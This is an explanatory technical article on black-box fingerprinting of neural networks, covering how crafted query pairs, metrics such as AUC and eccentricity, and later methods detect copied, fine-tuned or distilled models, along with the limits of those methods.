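# Black-box fingerprinting of neural networks: using crafted queries to detect stolen and distilled models

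## Background: copied models, distilled models and testing by query

Black-box fingerprinting tests whether one neural network was derived from another. The owner of a network sends a chosen set of inputs to the suspect network and compares its answers with those of their own. A copy should agree with the original on those inputs much more often than a network that somebody else built from scratch for the same job. The method is called "black-box" because the owner can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the suspect network. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, but the public disputes are about language models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models to improve their own. In September 2026, three US security agencies named six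 Chinese companies in an advisory on the same practice, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The owner's network is the protected model, and the network under test is the suspect model. A derived model is any model made from the protected one, whether by altering its weights or by training on its outputs. An independent model does the same task, and can be very similar, but its makers did not use the protected model. In *LiteGuard*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) count a network as independent even if its makers used the same training data, so long as they trained it from scratch with a different random seed or architecture. A test that measured only how well a suspect model does the task would wrongly flag every competent independent model as derived.

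### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs on which much of this research runs, has ten labels. Between the pixels and the label sit the layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights in those sums. The numbers that come out of the middle layers are the network's internal features, a summary of the picture in whatever terms training happened to settle on. The last layer converts the features into one score per class, the logits, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

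$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the gaps between logits. The gap between the two highest logits is called the margin, and it measures how far the network is from giving a different label.

For most pictures the margin is very large. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured it for several trained classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the median probability of the top class was above 0.99999. Some pictures were much closer to a change of label, with a margin below one unit for about 2.4% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 13.4% on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes.

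### Taking the weights, or training on the answers

Somebody who wants another firm's model can get it in two quite different ways, and the traces differ too.

The direct way to copy a model is to take its weights, through a break-in or a leak. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Miqu, a language model that leaked onto the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. A thief who wants to hide the model's origin then alters it. Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on new data. Pruning deletes the weights or neurons that contribute least, and quantisation stores each weight with less precision. The thief can also keep the early layers, whose features tend to be useful for many tasks, and train a new final part for a different task. The thief can combine these alterations, commonly by pruning and then fine-tuning, and will choose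 ones that reduce accuracy only slightly, since a broken copy is useless.

A model can also be copied without access to its weights. In model extraction, an attacker sends the protected model many inputs, collects the answers and builds a copy from them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe the attacker's problem as achieving fidelity, meaning a close match between the copy and the target, with a limited number of queries. For very simple models, the attacker can use algebra. Each answer from a logistic regression gives an equation in its parameters, and one to four queries per parameter are enough to recover them exactly. This becomes impractical for large networks, so the attacker instead trains a new network on the answers, often with a different architecture. The new network may share no weights with the original,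 which leaves only the behaviour of the two models to compare.

Training a network on another network's outputs is distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form, and they had nothing illicit in mind: they wanted to compress a large, slow model into a small one. It remains a normal technique. Anthropic itself points out that AI laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. The large model is the teacher, $f$, and the small one is the student, $g_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. In the notation of Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, training minimises

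$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{hard}}(g_\theta(x), y) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{soft}}(g_\theta(x), f(x))$$

over training inputs $x$ with true labels $y$. The hard term penalises the student for missing the true label. The soft term penalises it for departing from the teacher's probabilities, typically through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At $\lambda = 0$ there is no teacher and this is ordinary training. An attacker who has a pile of unlabelled pictures and access to somebody else's classifier is at the opposite end, $\lambda = 1$, with the teacher's answers as the only guide.

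A teacher's output probabilities carry information about how it generalises that a bare label leaves out. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives it only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of being a carrot. Probabilities this small barely affect the student's training, so distillation raises the temperature $T$ to make them larger. If one logit exceeds another by 10, the first class is about 22,000 times as probable as the second at $T=1$, but only about 7 times as probable at $T=5$. At very high temperatures, the soft term becomes equivalent to matching the teacher's logits directly, provided each set of logits is centred on zero.

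The effect can be large. Hinton and colleagues trained a big network that made 67 errors on the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained normally and 74 when also trained to match the big network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the pictures used for distillation, so the student could learn what a 3 looks like only from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. After one correction to its bias against the unseen class, the student still got 98.6% of the test 3s right.

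This result is encouraging for fingerprinting because it shows that a student can inherit its teacher's behaviour on inputs absent from its training. But a handwritten 3 is an ordinary input. Whether a student also inherits its teacher's behaviour on strange, specially made inputs has to be tested separately.

### Boundaries, and why separate networks err differently

If a classifier takes only two numbers as input, each input can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose the training data are circles on the left and crosses on the right. Training draws a line between them, called the decision boundary, and the classifier labels points on one side "circle" and points on the other "cross". A second network trained on the same data also separates the circles from the crosses, but its boundary takes a different route through the empty space between them. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis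 Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) includes a drawing of two such boundaries with equal test accuracy. The networks disagree on points that fall between the two boundaries, so querying both with one of those points distinguishes them even though their accuracy scores do not.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input numbers rather than two, and here the sheet of paper misleads somewhat. On paper, a typical circle is a long way from the line. In a space with thousands of dimensions there is nearly always some direction in which the boundary is close, and a change too small for a person to notice will cross it. The altered picture is an adversarial example. Formally, for a picture $x$ with label $y$, one looks for the nearest $\hat{x}$ that changes the answer:

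$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|x - \hat{x}\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\hat{x}) \neq y$$

One computes how the margin responds to each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that shrinks the margin, and repeats. This calculation requires access to the network's internals, which the owner of the protected model has. According to Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, the result is useful as evidence because the change typically flips the protected model's answer but leaves independent models largely unaffected, since their boundaries are in different places. A thief can respond with adversarial training, which means training the copy further on a mixture of clean pictures and adversarial examples. This moves the boundaries that the test relies on.

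The different routes come from chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, and running calculations in parallel on graphics processors adds some variation. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how this affects the finished networks. They trained image classifiers from several random starts and calculated the fraction of test pictures that two networks labelled differently. Networks from different starts reached similar accuracy but disagreed far more than snapshots from a single training run, which were largely alike. They also disturbed the weights of one finished network in several ways, such as stepping in random directions or switching off random units, and its predictions changed little. A thief's alterations are not random, so the result does not transfer directly, but it suggests why a moderately altered copy would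 remain recognisable.

Networks trained separately still share some errors. In *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019), networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starts learned the examples in the same order and consistently misclassified many of the same ones. Some pictures are hard or badly labelled, and every network has trouble with them. This is compatible with *Deep Ensembles*, since networks can share a core of common errors and differ on the rest. But a shared mistake is good evidence of copying only if independent networks rarely make it. The overlap in errors grows when networks have a common ancestor. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) notes that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point are necessarily less diverse than networks with separate random starts. If two firms fine-tune the same public model, their networks may therefore look related even though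 neither firm copied the other.

### How much the tester can read

The owner normally has full access to the protected model, including its weights and training data, but access to the suspect model varies. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) sets out the range. At the lowest level of access, the suspect returns only a label. At higher levels, it returns the top few labels in order, then the full probabilities or logits, and finally the tester can obtain gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. A tester who has the suspect's weights can compute all of these and also read the internal features. The literature uses "white-box" for access to the weights, "black-box" for queries alone and "grey-box" for partial access to the model's internals.

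A single label out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while a vector of ten probabilities can reveal much more, including how close the input is to each boundary. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) makes the same observation about what students learn from: if a teacher assigns high probability to several classes, the image probably lies near the boundary between them. This extra information helps both extractors and testers. Whoever runs a suspect model can return only the label, which hampers the test with little inconvenience to ordinary customers.

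Access is less uniform for language models because providers' interfaces return different information. *DistillGuard* (2026) treats distillation through a commercial interface as training on the outputs alone, with no logits, whereas *Caliber* (2026) describes production interfaces that return log-probabilities for the most likely candidates. A method that needs log-probabilities may therefore work with one provider and not another. In the usual setup, the suspected student can only be queried. Shi and colleagues study the reverse case, in which the student's weights are public and its possible teachers are available only through query interfaces.

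### Fingerprints and watermarks

A fingerprint here is a set of inputs together with the protected model's answers to them. Making one does not change the model. A watermark is a signal that the owner adds to the model, for example by training it to give an odd answer to a secret trigger, and later looks for with a key.

Researchers use the terms "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues found that one group calls secret-trigger methods "instructional fingerprinting" and another calls them "backdoor watermarking". *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "fingerprint" for both watermarks and fingerprints, and separates intrinsic from invasive ones. The distinction between watermarks and fingerprints is worth keeping because they have different weaknesses. An owner has to embed a watermark before the theft, and changing the model can open new security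 holes. Fingerprinting can be done after the theft, even for a model that has been in public use for years, but Godinot and colleagues stress that, unlike watermarking, it has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms. Its reliability therefore has to be established by testing it on models of known origin.

### What a fingerprint has to do

Godinot and colleagues list four requirements for a fingerprinting test. It should flag an exact copy (effectiveness), still flag the copy after fine-tuning, pruning or extraction (robustness), not flag independent models (uniqueness), and use few queries (efficiency). Efficiency matters partly because thousands of odd inputs from one customer may alert whoever runs the suspect model. Published schemes use between about 100 and 128,000 queries.

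Making a fingerprint more robust tends to make it less unique. A point just across the protected model's decision boundary is unlikely to lie across an independent model's boundary, so it is good evidence of copying. But if a thief's fine-tuning shifts the boundary slightly, the point can end up on the wrong side, and the test misses the copy. A point further from the boundary is more likely to stay on the same side after fine-tuning, but it is also more likely to fool independent models.

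Every scheme has the same three parts, which Godinot and colleagues call query sampling, representation and detection. Query sampling is the choice of inputs, which may be ordinary pictures, adversarial examples or purely synthetic patterns. Representation puts the two models' answers into a form that can be compared, either as raw labels or as a record of how similarly each model answers each pair of inputs. Detection turns the comparison into a verdict, usually with a threshold that the owner has set by running the test on a pool of unrelated models. Parts from different schemes can be combined, and Godinot and colleagues built about a hundred new schemes this way.

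### Counting the errors

Suppose an owner tests a fingerprint of 100 inputs on nine models of known origin and scores each model by how many of its answers match the protected model's. Four derived models score 95, 90, 70 and 40. Five independent models score 60, 30, 20, 15 and 10. With a threshold of 50, the test flags three of the four derived models, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five independent models, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 65 eliminates the false positive, and the test still flags the same three derived models. With a threshold of 35, the test flags all four derived models but also the independent model that scored 60.

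The AUC, or "area under the curve", does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the derived model scores higher in all but one (40 against 60), so the AUC is 19/20, or 0.95. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies.

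A test can have a high AUC and still be useless for accusing anyone. If one of ten independent models scores above every derived model and the other nine score below them all, the AUC is 0.9. But any threshold high enough to avoid flagging that one model also misses every derived model. Godinot and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate with the false positive rate held below 5%. In this example, that true positive rate is zero. Measuring it takes a fair number of independent models, because with only ten, the smallest false positive rate above zero is 10%.

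In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues use AUC to measure how well their method ranks candidate teachers for a given student. A high AUC means that the true teacher tends to outrank the wrong ones, but it doesn't by itself show how often the method would flag a student that had no teacher.

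## Queries that reproduce a teacher's internal features

A network's layers discard information, so two very different pictures can produce nearly the same internal features. From that layer on, the network processes them as if they were the same picture. The matching pairs depend on the weights, so a copy of the layers will have the same pairs, while a network with other weights will usually have different ones. A tester can therefore search the protected model for two very different pictures with matching features, send both to the suspect model and check whether it gives them the same answer.

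*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced this test. In transfer learning, a developer keeps a trained network's early layers and adds new final layers for another task, such as telling dogs from cats. Chen and colleagues call the original network the teacher and the new one the student. Unlike a student in distillation, this student contains some of the teacher's weights and may never have been trained on the teacher's outputs. The developer can freeze the copied layers, so that they stay identical to the teacher's, or fine-tune them along with the new ones.

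Chen and colleagues write mostly from an attacker's point of view. An attacker who learns which public network a commercial service runs on knows most of what is inside the black box, and can steal or fool the rest with less effort. They also suggest that a teacher's owner could use the test to find students built for purposes the owner objects to. The procedure is the same for both uses. The tester has a list of candidate teachers with their weights, knows nothing about the student's training data, and gets a single label back for each query.

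### Building a pair

Write $F_T$ for the layers of candidate teacher $T$ that the student may have copied. The tester takes an ordinary photograph $x$, the probing input, and looks for a synthetic picture $x'$ with the same features:

$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \|F_T(\tilde{x}) - F_T(x)\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \tilde{x} \in [0, 255]$$

The formula does not require $x'$ to look like $x$. Each picture in these experiments consists of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), and the deep layers output far fewer. Many different pictures must therefore have nearly the same features.

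The limits of 0 and 255 are the range of a pixel value, and plain gradient descent would wander outside them. Chen and colleagues get round this by replacing each pixel value with a new variable $w$:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{255}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the search can move $w$ freely and still produce legal pixel values. At $w = 0$ the pixel value is 127.5, and at $w = 2$ it is about 250. The search starts from $w = 0$ everywhere, which is a uniform grey picture, and takes 30,000 steps with Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. The teacher's weights stay fixed throughout.

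The search always leaves a small gap between the two sets of features, and rounding the pixels to whole numbers widens it. The tester therefore finishes by running $x$ and $x'$ through the complete teacher, including its own final layers. If the teacher gives them different labels, the tester discards $x'$ and makes another. The remaining pairs are the fingerprint. The tester can make them without querying the suspect and reuse them on any number of students.

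A toy example shows why the pairs distinguish one teacher from another. Suppose a picture has only three numbers, $(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. Teacher A computes the features $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_3)$ and teacher B computes $(x_1 - x_2,\ x_3)$. For the inputs (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), teacher A computes the same features, (2, 1), while teacher B computes (2, 1) for the first and (−2, 1) for the second. Now suppose a student labels its inputs by the sign of the first feature. A student built on A labels both inputs "positive", but one built on B labels the first "positive" and the second "negative".

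The test compares a suspect's answers to two queries and does not use the teacher's labels once the pair has passed its check. In an illustration in their slides, Chen and colleagues have the teacher label both pictures "airplane" while the student labels both "bird". The test can therefore work on a student with an entirely different list of labels, which would rule out comparing its answers directly with the teacher's.

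### From matching answers to a verdict

For each candidate teacher, the tester sends that candidate's pairs of inputs to the suspect model and records the matching proportion, which is the share of pairs whose two inputs receive the same label. Seven candidates give a vector of seven proportions. The tester identifies the candidate with the highest proportion as the teacher if that proportion reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise answers "none of these".

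Chen and colleagues derive the threshold from guessing. A classifier that picks at random among $c$ classes gives two pictures the same label with probability $1/c$, so $\tau$ has to be higher than that, and they use $1.5/c$. With a hundred classes, however, this is only 0.015. They therefore ran a calibration on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. They trained five students on each candidate teacher, drew up 20 random lists that left out some of the teachers, and counted how often each threshold gave the right verdict. A value of 0.3 produced many true positives and few false ones. The final rule is

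$$\tau = \max\left(\frac{1.5}{c},\ 0.3\right)$$

so the threshold is 0.75 for two classes and 0.3 for five or more.

For example, a ten-class student might have seven candidate teachers with matching proportions of 0.9, 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The first candidate is far above 0.3 and is judged to be the teacher. Chen and colleagues measure how far the winner stands out using the eccentricity, which is the gap between the two highest proportions divided by the standard deviation of all of them. The standard deviation here is about 0.25, so the eccentricity is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.25, or about 2.4.

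If the true teacher were missing from the list, the highest remaining share would be 0.3, which just reaches the threshold, so the rule would wrongly identify another candidate as the teacher. The eccentricity of the six remaining shares would be only about 0.8, but Chen and colleagues treat eccentricity as a measure of confidence and don't use it to decide the verdict.

Their other measure of confidence is the entropy of the labels in the matching pairs of the winning candidate:

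$$H = -\sum_{y} \hat{p}(y) \log \hat{p}(y)$$

where $\hat{p}(y)$ is the fraction of those pairs that received label $y$. If all 90 matches carry the label "1", the entropy is zero. If they divide evenly among ten labels, it is 3.3 bits. Ninety matches on a single label are weak evidence, since a broken classifier that answered "1" to everything would produce them too.

### Results on students with frozen layers

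In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues downloaded seven public image classifiers to use as teachers. From each teacher they built students for six tasks, with three designs of final layers per task, for a total of 126 students. The tasks included telling dogs from cats, recognising handwritten digits, classifying CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and identifying attributes of celebrities' faces. With the copied layers frozen and 100 pairs per candidate, the true teacher had the highest matching proportion in all 126 cases. Two of the teachers were versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that different organisations had trained on the same dataset, ImageNet. The test also distinguished between the students of these two teachers, so it does more than recognise an architecture.

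Far fewer pairs would have been enough. With one pair per candidate, the test attributed 40% of the students correctly, compared with one in seven by guessing. Ten pairs gave 95%, and 50 pairs were enough to attribute all 126 correctly. Each pair takes two queries, so 50 pairs for each of seven candidates take 700 queries. Chen and colleagues also ran an older method that crafts an image to drive nearly all of a teacher's features to zero and requires the student's confidence scores. Their own method, which uses only labels, was competitive with it once they allowed more than ten pairs.

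The results were clearer when the student had more classes. Chen and colleagues sent pairs made from VGG19 to students built on VGG16, a closely related architecture. On three dogs-against-cats students, 66%, 76% and 86% of the pairs matched, compared with 13%, 4% and 8% on the corresponding CIFAR-100 students. With only two possible labels, a pair has a good chance of matching whatever the features are.

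The results are weaker for models with no teacher among the candidates. Chen and colleagues built 18 students on GoogLeNet, which they left out of the candidates, and trained 36 more networks from scratch. The test correctly returned "none of these" for 13 of the 18 and 31 of the 36. It wrongly named a candidate for the other ten of the 54 models, a false positive rate of 18.5%. An attacker who wants to know what a service runs on can tolerate that rate, but an owner who intends to accuse somebody needs a much lower one.

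### False matches

Some of these errors occur because a student can give matching answers to a pair made for a teacher it wasn't built on. In the toy example, a student built on teacher B might label inputs by the sign of the second feature, $x_3$. Both inputs have $x_3 = 1$, so the student gives matching answers to a pair made for teacher A. In the experiments, pairs made from AlexNet reached a matching proportion of 0.86 on a digit classifier built on VGG19.

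A photograph of an aeroplane and a synthetic pattern are both unlike anything in a digit classifier's training data, and the classifier may well label both "1". *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) suggests that this is common. It reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often converge towards one constant answer, close to the best guess it could make without seeing the input. If 90% of a ten-class model's answers go to one label, two unrelated pictures will get the same label at least 81% of the time, rather than the 10% assumed in the guessing argument behind the threshold.

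To deal with this, Chen and colleagues remove the matching pairs that have the most frequent label. The remaining pairs form the supporting set. If 60 of 100 pairs match, with 50 labelled "1", six "7" and four "3", the supporting set has ten pairs. They accept a verdict only if the set is large enough to rule out what they call a random classifier, one whose weights are unrelated to the task. As long as the set is too small, the tester sends more pairs, until the query budget runs out.

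The required size comes from a short argument. Let $p_1 \geq p_2 \geq \dots$ be the probabilities with which such a classifier gives each label. They sum to one, so $p_2$ is at most 1/2. If the answers to $x$ and $x'$ are unrelated, the chance that $x'$ receives the same label as $x$ is therefore at most 1/2 for every label except the most common. For $K$ matches on the less common labels, the chance is at most $(1/2)^K$. To bring this below a significance level $\alpha$, one needs

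$$K \geq \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

which for $\alpha = 0.01$ means seven matches.

The argument bounds the probability of only one particular list of answers, but a hundred pairs can produce seven such matches in a huge number of ways. If a two-class model picks either label with equal probability for every picture, about 50 of 100 pairs will match, and usually more than 20 of those will carry the less common label. The model therefore reaches the required seven matches almost every time, whereas a real test at the 1% level would pass it 1% of the time. The ordinary threshold rejects this model because 50% is below 75%. But a ten-class model that chose at random between two of its labels would pass both rules, and only its low eccentricity would reveal it. So $\alpha$ is not the error rate of the supporting set, though the set is a sensible screen against constant answers.

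Chen and colleagues applied the screen to the 126 students with four kinds of probing input. Every verdict that passed was correct, but many did not pass. With ten pairs per candidate made from ordinary photographs, the plain rule was right for 120 students, but only 32 verdicts passed the screen. With 100 pairs, all 126 passed. Every student's true teacher was on the list, so these figures measure confusion between teachers and don't show how often the screen would clear an independent model.

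The choice of probing input matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues tried random noise in place of photographs, to test the method without realistic pictures. Students often gave the noise a single label, so the matching pairs had low entropy. With 100 pairs per candidate, only 82 of the 126 verdicts were right, and 41 of those 82 passed the screen. Pictures that resemble the student's training data work best because they produce varied labels. Probing with handwritten digits attributed every digit classifier correctly and gave 121 correct verdicts out of 126 overall.

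### Why the pairs have to come from deep layers

Chen and colleagues had to choose which layer's features to match. For a picture of an aeroplane, matching an early layer produced a synthetic picture that still showed the aeroplane, while matching a late layer produced what looked like abstract noise. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so a picture can only reproduce their output by containing nearly the same edges and textures. Any competent network is likely to give such a near-copy the same label as the original, so matching labels on the pair are little evidence that one network was copied from another.

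Neuroscientists had been making similar pictures to test whether networks ignore the same differences between pictures as people do. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from white noise and adjusted it until its features at a chosen layer matched those of a natural picture. Features that match at one layer also match at every later one, because each layer receives only the output of the layer before. People could barely recognise the synthetic pictures from the last layers, and sorted them into 16 categories at close to chance. Twenty-eight other networks also generally failed to recognise the late-layer pictures from a standard ResNet50, a widely used image classifier.

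*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes such quirks to a network's training data and architecture. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) found in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* that random initialization alone can produce them. They trained two networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, changing only the random initialization. On ordinary pictures, the two networks' features were almost identical, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on a standard similarity index. They then used each network in turn to make pictures whose features in that network matched those of CIFAR-10 photographs. The two networks gave the same label to 52% of the pictures made with the first network and 35% of those made with the second.

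A copy with frozen layers should match on nearly every pair, far more than an independent network would, which helps fingerprinting. But both 35% and 52% are above the threshold of 0.3 that Chen and colleagues use for ten classes. Nanda and colleagues compared two networks trained for the same task on the same data, whereas Chen's student networks had new tasks. Still, an owner is most likely to suspect a rival's network for the same task, and 0.3 looks too low for that case.

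Adversarial training removes most of this disagreement between networks. When Nanda and colleagues trained both networks this way, the networks agreed on about 90% of the synthetic pictures. Feather and colleagues also found that other networks recognised the pictures more often when the pictures came from adversarially trained ones. An owner who trains a model to resist attacks may therefore make it harder to fingerprint by this method.

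A developer can discard the teacher's last layers along with its classifier and keep only the earlier ones, which makes pairs matched at the discarded layers useless. Chen and colleagues divided each teacher into blocks separated by pooling layers, which shrink the picture. If the tester does not know how many blocks the student kept, they suggest making pairs for each possible depth, from the shallowest to the deepest, and stopping when the verdict turns to "none of these". With the last block removed, the test still attributed all 126 students correctly. With the last two removed, accuracy fell to 65.87%, or 83 students. Nanda and colleagues found a similar pattern in separately trained networks, which shared more of their matching pictures in early layers than in late ones, even when one network had learned CIFAR-10 and the other CIFAR-100.

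### Fine-tuning and deliberate evasion

So far we have assumed that the copied layers stay frozen. Fine-tuning changes their weights, so two pictures that used to produce the same features begin to produce different ones. In the toy example, suppose fine-tuning changes A's first feature from $x_1 + x_2$ to $x_1 + 0.8x_2$. The two inputs now give 2 and 1.6, which have the same sign, so the answers still match. If the feature became $x_1 - 0.1x_2$ instead, they would give 2 and −0.2, and the answers would no longer match.

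Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the last one to five blocks of each student, and accuracy generally fell as they fine-tuned more. Eccentricity dropped sharply for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, but less for AlexNet and the two VGG networks. The first three all use batch normalisation, which Chen and colleagues suspect is the cause. A batch-normalisation layer rescales its input using a running mean and variance of past inputs. Fine-tuning on new images updates these statistics, which can change the features a great deal. The learning rate also confounds the trend with depth, because Chen and colleagues cut it a hundredfold when they fine-tuned four or five blocks. The lower rate limited how far each weight could move and may have raised accuracy again.

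A related experiment tested teachers with a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Chen and colleagues made the faulty teachers by fine-tuning clean ones, then tried to distinguish students of the faulty teachers from students of the clean ones. The test identified the right teacher for 19 of 27 students of faulty teachers and 15 of 27 students of clean ones. Networks recently derived from the same network share many of their matching pairs, so the test is better at identifying which group of related networks a teacher belongs to than at identifying the exact teacher.

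Two defences weakened the test on 21 students for CIFAR-10. The simpler one randomly crops each incoming picture to 85% of its area and stretches it back to full size. Students can still classify most ordinary photographs after this, but it disrupts the finely tuned pattern that the synthetic pictures depend on. Correct verdicts fell from 21 to 13, and the students' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.5% to 72.3%. The other defence retrains the whole student with an added term that rewards features unlike the teacher's. Correct verdicts fell to seven, while average accuracy was 79.1%, slightly higher than without any defence. Making the pairs from earlier blocks did not restore the test's performance against either defence. Retraining the whole network gives up some of the savings of copying, but a thief who knows about the test and can retrain the student has a good chance of escaping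 detection.

### Later tests for copied layers

Chen and colleagues need each candidate's weights, because the search for $x'$ uses gradients. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, do without them. Their candidates are encoders, networks that output the features themselves and that some companies rent out through a query interface. The search minimises the same kind of distance, $L(x)$, between the features of a synthetic picture and those of a photograph. To find which way to change the picture, Fu and colleagues nudge it backwards and forwards along $S$ random directions $\mu_s$ and watch how the distance responds:

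$$\nabla L(x) \approx \frac{d}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{L(x + \epsilon\mu_s) - L(x - \epsilon\mu_s)}{2\epsilon}\, \mu_s$$

Here $d$ is the number of input values and $\epsilon$ is the size of the nudge. With 100 directions, each step takes 200 queries. Making 50 synthetic pictures at 100 steps each takes a million queries per candidate, which Fu and colleagues price at about $100. All of these queries go to the candidate encoder, and the suspect service receives only the finished pictures.

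In tests on 18 image classification services built for the paper from six frozen encoders, the attack identified the encoder in 16 and returned no name for the other two. When the true encoder was removed from the candidate list for the six CIFAR-10 services, the attack wrongly named another encoder for one of them. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that the attack never makes a false-positive prediction, though six services are too few to estimate an error rate.

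To reach a verdict, they convert the candidates' matching proportions to z-scores, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and name a candidate if it alone exceeds 1.7. This rule ignores how many pairs matched. On one food classifier, it named the right encoder because one pair out of 50 matched for that encoder and none matched for the others. The maximum z-score also depends on the number of candidates. With six, it is 2.04, which the winner gets when all the others tie. With five it is 1.79, and with four it is 1.5, so a tester with four candidates could never name any of them. Removing the true encoder from a list of six leaves five, so the low error rate in that experiment is partly due to the lower maximum.

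Fu and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. Because LLaVA returns text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, they asked it to rate the similarity of the original and synthetic images from 0 to 1. The correct encoder scored highest of the seven candidates, at 0.73 against 0.66 for the runner-up. The basic idea therefore works on a model that answers in sentences, as long as its image encoder is an unaltered copy.

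Thieves can also reuse a classifier's layers in a network that draws boxes around objects or labels every pixel. Chen's pairs already cope with a new list of labels, but these networks don't return one label per picture at all. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniReFP*, reduce all such outputs to a list of the object classes present in the picture, which makes them comparable. They also replace the pair with a group of slightly altered training pictures, and choose the alterations by minimising

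$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ps} + \mathcal{L}_{pr} - \mathcal{L}_{ds} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{rg}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{pr}$ serves the same purpose as Chen's distance. It pulls the group's features on the protected model towards their average, at several layers at once. $\mathcal{L}_{ps}$ pulls the group's outputs towards one randomly chosen set of classes, and $\mathcal{L}_{rg}$, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the alterations small. The new term, $\mathcal{L}_{ds}$, measures how much the answers within the group vary on a set of independently trained reference networks. It is subtracted, so the search makes those answers vary more.

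Chen's search uses only the candidate teacher, so it doesn't ensure that an independent network will separate the two pictures. Nanda and colleagues had already shown that including a second network in the search can help considerably. When they made pictures that matched on one network and differed as much as possible on another, the second network's similarity index for the original and synthetic pictures dropped from about 0.6 to below 0.1. Even between adversarially trained networks, it fell from 0.93 to about 0.1. A picture tuned against one network may not work against another, so Geng and colleagues draw a fresh random subset of reference networks at every step. They report better results than existing methods both for layers reused in a new kind of task and for more common alterations such as fine-tuning.

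### Students that copied no layers

All these tests check for copied layers. If a student consists of the copied layers $F_T$ followed by new final layers $C$, its output for an image $x$ is $C(F_T(x))$. If $F_T(x) = F_T(x')$ for two images $x$ and $x'$, the student's outputs for them must also be equal, whatever $C$ is. A student trained only on the teacher's outputs does not contain $F_T$, so its outputs for $x$ and $x'$ need not be equal.

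The toy example shows how a student can match its teacher's labels on the training data without learning which input changes leave the teacher's features unchanged. Suppose teacher A labels inputs by the sign of $x_1 + x_2$, and somebody distils it using data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. A student that labels inputs by the sign of $x_1$ alone will agree with the teacher on every training input. Teacher A has the features (2, 1) for both (3, −1, 1) and (−1, 3, 1), but the student labels the first positive and the second negative.

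A perfect imitation of the teacher would still pass, because the final check in Chen's method ensures that the teacher gives both pictures the same label. The outcome therefore depends on how well the student imitates the teacher outside the training data, especially on synthetic pictures that look like noise. Chen and colleagues tested students with copied layers and networks trained from scratch, but no distilled networks. The evidence on distillation comes from experiments with other kinds of input.

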